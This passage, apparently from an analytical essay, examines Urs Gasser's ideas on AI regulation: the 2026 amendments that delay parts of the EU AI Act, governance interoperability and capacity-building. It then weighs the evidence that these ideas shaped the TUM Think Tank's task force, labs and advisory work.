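The Commission proposed to amend the Act in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The European Parliament (2026) approved the amended text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the changes entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates.

| Part of the Act | Original date | New date |
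|---|---|---|
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Other parts of the Act are already in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* describes. From December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the Act's risk-based structure is unchanged.

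The episode supports Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's point that lawmakers can revise their first attempt, since the EU took about eight months to amend a major law. It is much weaker evidence that lawmakers learn in the way the two recommend. Parliament said the delay was meant to make sure that the necessary standards and support measures were in place, which is a lesson about preparing to apply a law rather than about its effects. Nobody could yet know whether the high-risk rules protect job applicants or burden small companies too much, because the rules had never applied.

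Politics also played a large part. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger write that the Trump administration had put significant pressure on the EU to loosen its rules. Amnesty International warned that simplification would roll back people's rights. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger are uneasy about the certainty on both sides and, "putting the politics of AI regulation aside", defend revision as a feature of good regulation. But politics largely determines which lessons lawmakers act on, so a regulator may learn that a rule is too weak and still be unable to strengthen it.

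The delay also reduced legal certainty. The amendments took effect six days before the original deadline for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems. They gave companies that had waited another sixteen months, so those that had spent two years preparing gained little from it. If companies come to expect such delays, they will have less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

The new timetable slightly improves the order of events. Under the original, national sandboxes could have opened on the day the rules for stand-alone systems began to apply. They must now open at least four months earlier, which still leaves very little time to run a test, publish the result and change the guidance. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission also proposed an EU-level sandbox from 2028, but that would be too late to inform the first application of those rules.

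Some of the Act's rules will need revision sooner than others. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that only a few frontier developers can confidently assess whether a model exceeds that threshold. The rule relies on a single number, and better training methods can make it obsolete. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the number without rewriting the whole law, which is a modest, practical form of tentative governance.

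### Governance interoperability

Governance interoperability is the ability of different legal and regulatory systems to work together without becoming identical. Gasser took the idea from computing, where interoperable programs can exchange data even if different companies wrote them. He and his Harvard predecessor John Palfrey extended it to people, institutions and law in their book *Interop* (2012). In the 2024 essay, Gasser suggests that countries with different AI laws could align particular tools, such as risk assessments. A company could then assess its hiring software once and send the same document to regulators in Brussels and Singapore, who might still reach different decisions.

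Gasser prefers rules that can be revised to a single global rule because he thinks it is too early to know what that rule should be. He and Mayer-Schönberger argue in *On the Shoulders of Others* that harmonisation makes sense once the goals and methods of regulation are clear. Before then, it may lock every country into a rule that is inefficient or serves the wrong goal. They borrow the economist Joseph Schumpeter's distinction between companies that cut the cost of an existing product and those that invent a new one. They think AI regulation is still at the stage of invention. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) likewise contrasts the hope that the AI Act will set a global standard with a view of it as one approach among several.

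One published response to the 2024 essay, in *Second-Order Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is more sceptical. Its author, a fellow of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, thinks the diversity of rules may show a failure to agree as much as an emerging consensus. But Gasser had made a narrower claim, that there was growing agreement on the challenges and opportunities of AI but less agreement on what guardrails it needs. In *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation* (2024), he accepts that diverse rules raise costs, and defends experimentation provided regulators learn from one another.

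That condition is hard to meet. *AI regulation* (2025), a law journal article, describes governments competing for leadership in AI while companies try to capture the rules or exploit the differences between them. Regulators in that position have reasons to hide their failures. They also need some agreement on what counts as success, and at the 2024 panel Gasser complained that current strategies lack clear societal goals. If one country wants faster hiring and another wants fairer hiring, comparing their results won't show which has the better rule.

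### Capacity-building and who takes part

Capacity-building means giving people and organisations the skills and help they need to put rules into practice. A hospital or bank that wants to use AI must turn abstract legal duties into decisions about a particular system. Gasser recommends investing in AI literacy and technical assistance, and argues that such abilities often matter as much as high-level policy. The thirty-person company needs someone who can design a bias test, and the authority needs someone who can evaluate it. Von Knebel reports that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. If only the companies understand the technology, regulators may have to rely on what the companies choose to tell them.

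A Harvard professor who responded to the 2024 essay praised the call for capacity-building but thought unequal knowledge was only part of the problem. Individual users are not organised, so governments hear mostly from powerful and well-informed groups. The professor wanted workers' groups, Indigenous groups, charities and others to be "at the table" when people decide what a system is for, how much risk is acceptable and which data to use. Gasser calls for cooperation among many kinds of participants, but neither the essay nor the 2026 article explains how people without money or organisation would get a say.

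This affects what regulators learn as well as whether the process is fair. In the invented sandbox, the company and the authority chose to compare men with women. Rejected applicants might have asked whether the program also marks down people with disabilities or foreign qualifications. An authority could invite a trade union or a disability group to help write the test plan before anyone decides what to measure.

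## How far the ideas can be traced in the TUM Think Tank's work

The TUM Think Tank brings researchers together with officials, companies and citizens, which makes it an obvious place for Gasser to try out his ideas on learning and participation. Outsiders can't easily tell how far he has done so, because most of the public evidence comes from TUM, much of it from the press office, and other professors run many of the projects.

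### The Think Tank in late 2026

The Think Tank's mission is to create open spaces for dialogue, learning and experiment. According to its self-description (*TUM Think Tank*, on the website of the transport policy organisation Agora Verkehrswende), it always asks how people can design technologies "democratically, responsibly and human-centered" and how they can use them to "serve the good of society". The second question is close to the argument in *Guardrails* that society should decide what it wants before it turns to technology, but almost any university policy centre could ask it.

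Markus Siewert runs the Think Tank day to day. BST Europe's page *Markus Siewert* lists his main interests as AI, public sector innovation and digital politics. Much of the work happens in labs and programmes, each with its own leaders.

| Programme | Leaders or initiators | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Task Force | Urs Gasser, Enkelejda Kasneci | Guidance on AI that produces text, images or code |
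| Quantum Social Lab | Urs Gasser, Fabienne Marco, Philip Pfaller | Social effects of quantum technologies |
| Content Moderation Lab | Yannis Theocharis, Spyros Kosmidis | Speech on social media |
| Democratic Innovations Lab | Manon Westphal | New forms of citizen participation |
| Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship | Urs Gasser | Projects that join social science to other fields |

At least some of the Think Tank's funding is tied to individual projects. The German research ministry pays for the Quantum Social Lab's main project, and a private foundation and TUM share the cost of the fellowship. According to TUM's *Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship Program for Technology in Society*, doctoral students and recent postdocs can get up to €20,000 for a twelve-month project, plus desks at the Think Tank. Each applicant needs the support of two professors, one from Gasser's school and one from another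 TUM school, so fellows have to work across disciplines.

The Think Tank has recently expanded its work on democracy and the practical use of social science. The Munich School of Politics and Public Policy's *Contestatory Democracy* announced the Democratic Innovations Lab, which opened in November 2025 to study formats such as citizens' assemblies. In March 2026 the Think Tank joined a training programme that helps social scientists turn their findings into companies, advisory services or campaigns. In June, TUM (2026) named the Think Tank as one of seven bodies in a new Forum for Freedom and Democracy, a venue for civic education partly funded by a private donor. TUM announced the Forum's launch on 26 November.

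### A test for influence

A document that gives one of Gasser's ideas as the reason for something the Think Tank did would be strong evidence of influence. His leadership of a project is weaker evidence, because a dean and rector is named on many projects and colleagues may do most of the thinking. A resemblance between his ideas and the Think Tank's work is weaker still, because ideas like public participation have many sources.

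*Guardrails* came out too late to have led to either the Think Tank's founding or its Generative AI Task Force, which dates from April 2023. Gasser's earlier work could have shaped both the book and the Think Tank. He had already called for shared governance when he proposed the layered model, and the Think Tank combines research, teaching and advice much as the Berkman Klein Center did. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on his leadership and these similarities.

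The document that most clearly connects the book with the Think Tank is the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy's *The Global Digital Compact*, which presents the work of the school and the Think Tank as a contribution to a UN agreement on digital cooperation. It lists 33 projects under nine professors. Five of the projects are Gasser's, including *Guardrails* and his earlier book *Interop*, so the two institutions count the book as part of their joint work. Nothing in the list indicates that the book shaped the other 28 projects, which range from competition law to teenagers' sleep.

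### The Generative AI Task Force

TUM announced the Task Force on 19 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT and shortly after a group of experts had called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Becker (2023), of TUM's press office, describes three core activities:

- Developing guidelines and regulatory approaches quickly.
- Running a forum where companies, public bodies, civic groups and students can work through practical problems with TUM's experts.
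- Alerting people early to developments in AI, partly through formats designed together with citizens.

The 18 founding members included a radiation oncologist, a philosopher of science, several lawyers and a professor of design. TUM reports that membership later grew to more than 20 professorships, and that the Task Force contributes to policy debates and runs a "challenges forum" for the private sector.

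Some of the output was educational. *Generative AI Taskforce* (Garcia, 2024) describes a five-minute interview with a TUM professor about adding an AI assistant to the university's learning platform to answer students' questions quickly. In the most concrete project, the Think Tank, the Task Force and Bavaria's digital agency are bringing AI tools to the state's Supreme Audit Office, according to the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy's announcement, *Bavaria's administrations on the path to digital transformation*. This is capacity-building in Gasser's sense, since auditors who use AI themselves should be better able to question how other departments use it. The project offers practical help but does not change policy.

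The Task Force's plan fits Gasser's earlier thinking fairly well. Its quick guidelines match the layered model, which puts soft law before legislation, and Gasser, as co-chair, named guidelines as the first priority. The announcement also lists the Berkman Klein Center and its international network as partners. This documents an institutional link to his previous career, but the announcement cites none of his writings. Universities worldwide were working out a response to ChatGPT that spring, so TUM would probably have set up a similar group without him.

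Members of the Task Force also do work outside it. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, a group of TUM professors led by Gjergji Kasneci, one of the Task Force's founding members, proposed a plan for European AI. TUM's announcement, *Turning Regulatory Foresight into Tech Leadership*, lists the plan's main recommendations, including more chip and computing capacity, a European coordination council and transparent audits. The announcement mentions neither Gasser nor the Think Tank, and the plan's emphasis on industrial strength and technological sovereignty is not especially characteristic of Gasser's work.

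### The Quantum Social Lab

Gasser's influence is easiest to see in the Quantum Social Lab. Stanford Law School calls him the Lab's founder, and his professorship runs it jointly with the Think Tank. The Lab studies the social effects of newer quantum technologies, such as computers that might break current encryption and sensors that could improve medical imaging.

Its main project, QuantWorld, began in 2023 with TUM's university hospital and a cybersecurity research institute as partners. The team is building an online learning platform that uses art to explain what quantum technologies could mean for medicine, banking and mobility. TUM reports that students on a one-year scholarship help with the project and do their own research. In the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy's *A Quantum Leap in Socially Responsible Technology*, Gasser, the principal investigator, said that with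 AI, people had treated ethical and social issues "as an afterthought", and that QuantWorld was an attempt to be "more proactive and participatory".

The Lab also contributed to a policy proposal. In August 2025, Gasser and colleagues from Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford argued in *Science* that countries should agree on international technical standards for quantum technologies before they pass laws. When Becker (2025) asked him about this in *Quantum technologies*, Gasser said that legislators should draw red lines later, when they can foresee the applications more clearly.

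The proposal centres on a certificate for a company's management system, like those already used in medical technology. For example, nobody knows how hospitals will use quantum sensors in their scanners in ten years, so a detailed law could soon be out of date. But an independent inspector can still check whether a company that makes these sensors tests them properly, protects patients' data and considers who might be harmed before it releases a new version. A company that passes gets a certificate, which a legislature could make compulsory for dangerous uses once the risks are clearer.

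This is close to the sequence in the layered model of 2017, which Gasser also co-wrote, so there is real continuity in his thinking. Becker writes that the article incorporates the results of debates held by the Quantum Social Lab. This is the best-documented connection between the Think Tank and Gasser's ideas, but it shows the Think Tank influencing Gasser. Mauritz Kop, one of his co-authors, also gave a keynote at a forum that the Lab hosted in 2025, according to *Mauritz Kop Speaks at International Quantum Forum 2025 at Technical University Munchen*. The Lab seems to be partly a place where Gasser and his international colleagues develop their arguments.

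Gasser cited the AI Act as an example of the reverse order, with the law in place while experts were still rushing to write the standards that would explain how to comply. The EU later delayed the high-risk rules, partly because those standards were missing, which supports his criticism. However, the law also gave companies a reason to take the standards seriously. Without a deadline or the prospect of fines, the firms with the most to lose from a strict standard could delay it.

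Standards committees also fit poorly with the *Guardrails* principle of social anchoring. Gasser conceded to Becker that economically powerful organisations dominate some of them and that social perspectives are not equally represented, but said democratic institutions would still make the binding rules. By the time they do, companies may have built their products around the standard, which would make it hard for legislators to choose differently.

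### Global Tech Policy Practice and advice to governments

TUM credits Gasser with launching the Global Tech Policy Practice, a course that teaches students how governments make digital policy. More than a dozen speakers from different countries and disciplines taught it in autumn 2024. *Teaching in the Global Tech Policy Practice at TUM* (2024), written by one of these speakers, describes the course as a general introduction to governance followed by specific policy cases and methods of policymaking. The speaker's talks covered American support for AI in the public interest, data as a shared resource, and quick, simple studies for involving the public in policy.

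The course is a form of capacity-building. Its comparison of cases from several countries also fits Gasser's idea of governance interoperability, since officials can align their tools only if they understand one another's systems. But comparative cases and visiting practitioners are common in public policy teaching, so his role as founder is better evidence of influence than the course's content.

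His advice to governments is more distinctive. Besides chairing Thailand's advisory panel, TUM reports, he wrote an essay with Constanze Albrecht about the country's efforts to build capacity for AI governance. He also took part in a webinar held by Brazil's data protection authority on its pilot sandbox for AI. The list of projects for the UN agreement includes work with Mauritius and Colombia, and his membership of a UNESCO group that advises countries on AI ethics. Capacity-building and sandboxes are both central to his 2024 essay on AI governance, so he is clearly applying the same ideas in his advisory work.

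It is less clear how much of this advice can be attributed to the Think Tank. TUM presents it as the work of Gasser's professorship, in collaboration with the Think Tank and international partners. Governments that want Gasser's opinion may not mind which of his institutions it comes through. Some of the wider circle's advice has nothing to do with TUM. The lecturer from the policy course also briefed Latin American ministers in Chile and joined expert discussions on Costa Rica's AI strategy, which *Advising Institutions on Emerging Technologies* attributes to the lecturer's own work and to the network of centres that began at Harvard.

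TUM names the governments and international organisations that Gasser's team advises, but it doesn't name any law or policy that changed as a result. The advice may still have had an effect, since ministries rarely say whose suggestions they followed. But a university press office would have good reason to publicise a clear success. An outside evaluation, like Caribou Digital's of the Harvard AI initiative, would need to interview the officials and compare drafts written before and after the advice.

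### Online platforms

The Trustworthy Tech Challenge is about which practices of technology companies people consider fair. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Trustworthy Tech Challenge* (2024) announced the challenge's public phase on 12 February 2024, with the University of Exeter and Gasser's school at TUM as partners. Trisha Prabhu, then a Harvard undergraduate, led it.

The project starts from the legal idea of an information fiduciary. A doctor has a duty to put patients' interests first because patients depend on the doctor's knowledge and have to trust it. Some legal scholars argue that companies holding large amounts of personal data should have a similar duty to their users. But a court could enforce this duty only if it knew what loyalty to a user requires. The survey explores what people think about that question. On the Berkman Klein Center's website for the project, participants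 spend about ten minutes on scenarios about invented companies, such as a taxi app called Ridely and a dating app called Soulmate. TUM's *Trustworthy Tech Challenge* explains that the survey assigns people the role of an app's user or its chief executive. This could show whether people's idea of fairness depends on their role.

A duty based on such answers would be socially anchored in the *Guardrails* sense, because it would start from what people regard as fair. But the Challenge is weak evidence about the Think Tank. Gasser is one of the Challenge's two heads at TUM, but TUM describes his professorship as "supporting" a Harvard project, and the partner in the launch announcement is his school, not the Think Tank. The project mainly shows that he kept working with his former colleagues.

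The Think Tank's own research on platforms comes from its Content Moderation Lab, led by the political scientist Theocharis of TUM and Kosmidis of Oxford. In autumn 2024, they and their colleagues surveyed about 13,500 people in ten countries. According to TUM's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025), 79% thought platforms should remove incitements to violence, including 63% in the United States. People disagreed much more about who should be responsible for a safe environment on platforms: 35% chose the platforms, 31% individual citizens and 30% governments. Support for government responsibility ranged from 14% in Slovakia to 37% in Germany and France.

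These results are useful for Gasser's argument about interoperability because they suggest that many countries could agree to remove the most dangerous posts while disagreeing about who should enforce the rules. Kosmidis drew a similar conclusion, that cultural and legal differences make global regulation harder. But he and Theocharis were already holding a workshop on content moderation at the Think Tank in October 2023, before the book came out (Munich School of Politics and Public Policy, 2023). The lab has its own leaders and research questions, and its only connection with Gasser's ideas is that they are similar.

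The lab has also taken its findings outside the university. In *Teaching & Workshops*, Friederike Quint, who co-wrote the survey, lists a two-day workshop on toxic speech in December 2024 with people from government, industry and civil society, and a session at a Berlin conference on digital society in May 2025. Such meetings can inform officials, but that falls far short of producing a new rule.

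### Other explanations

TUM's own strategy of human-centred engineering may explain both the Think Tank and Gasser's appointment. TUM's president, Thomas Hofmann, presented QuantWorld as a step towards responsible, socially accepted technology. When the Think Tank joined the training programme for social scientists in 2026, he called this kind of work a key part of TUM's strategy, the TUM AGENDA 2030+ (Becker, 2026, *New program for spin-offs from the social sciences*). Another dean would have had the same strategy to carry out, but would probably have had less interest in quantum standards and fewer contacts at Harvard.

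The department of science, technology and society is an even closer alternative source of these ideas. In October 2025 its researchers launched the Public Science Lab, which will work closely with the Think Tank and involve the public in research from the beginning. Anne Rademacher, a professor of sustainable urban environments, gave an example in *TUM launches Public Science Lab* (Becker, 2025). Scientific models can calculate how a region should share scarce water, but the result will not be good unless people have first decided how to weigh farming against a fountain or a garden pool. Her point is very close to the fourth step of the argument in *Guardrails*, but nothing suggests that she took it from the book. Scholars in her field have studied public participation in technology for decades.

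The same goes for experiments. A researcher from TransforM, a large TUM research cluster on technology and social change, told the science news service idw that an earlier TUM project had tested new forms of mobility in "sandboxes". Gasser's team contributes to TransforM by studying how governance of quantum and fusion technology can become "anticipatory, adaptive, and responsive", as TUM puts it. This sounds like tentative governance, but the vocabulary is now common at TUM. The latest call for Schiedel fellowships uses almost the same adjectives for a topic taken from TransforM as a whole.

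The project with the Bavarian auditors fits Siewert's interest in the public sector at least as well as it fits Gasser's essays. The available money may also have made some topics more attractive than others. The research ministry paid for a project that explains quantum technology to the public, and a grant from the Novo Nordisk Foundation supported the *Science* article. But Gasser may have chosen the topics first and then found the money.

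University policy centres usually run task forces, fellowships and workshops and advise ministries, so these activities are weak evidence of Gasser's influence. His more unusual ideas, such as decision governance, thick and thin rules, or laws designed to be easy to withdraw, would be easier to recognise, but the announcements of the Task Force, QuantWorld and the content moderation survey mention none of them. A Think Tank project that helped a Bavarian authority try out a rule, measure the results and drop the rule if it failed would be much stronger evidence.
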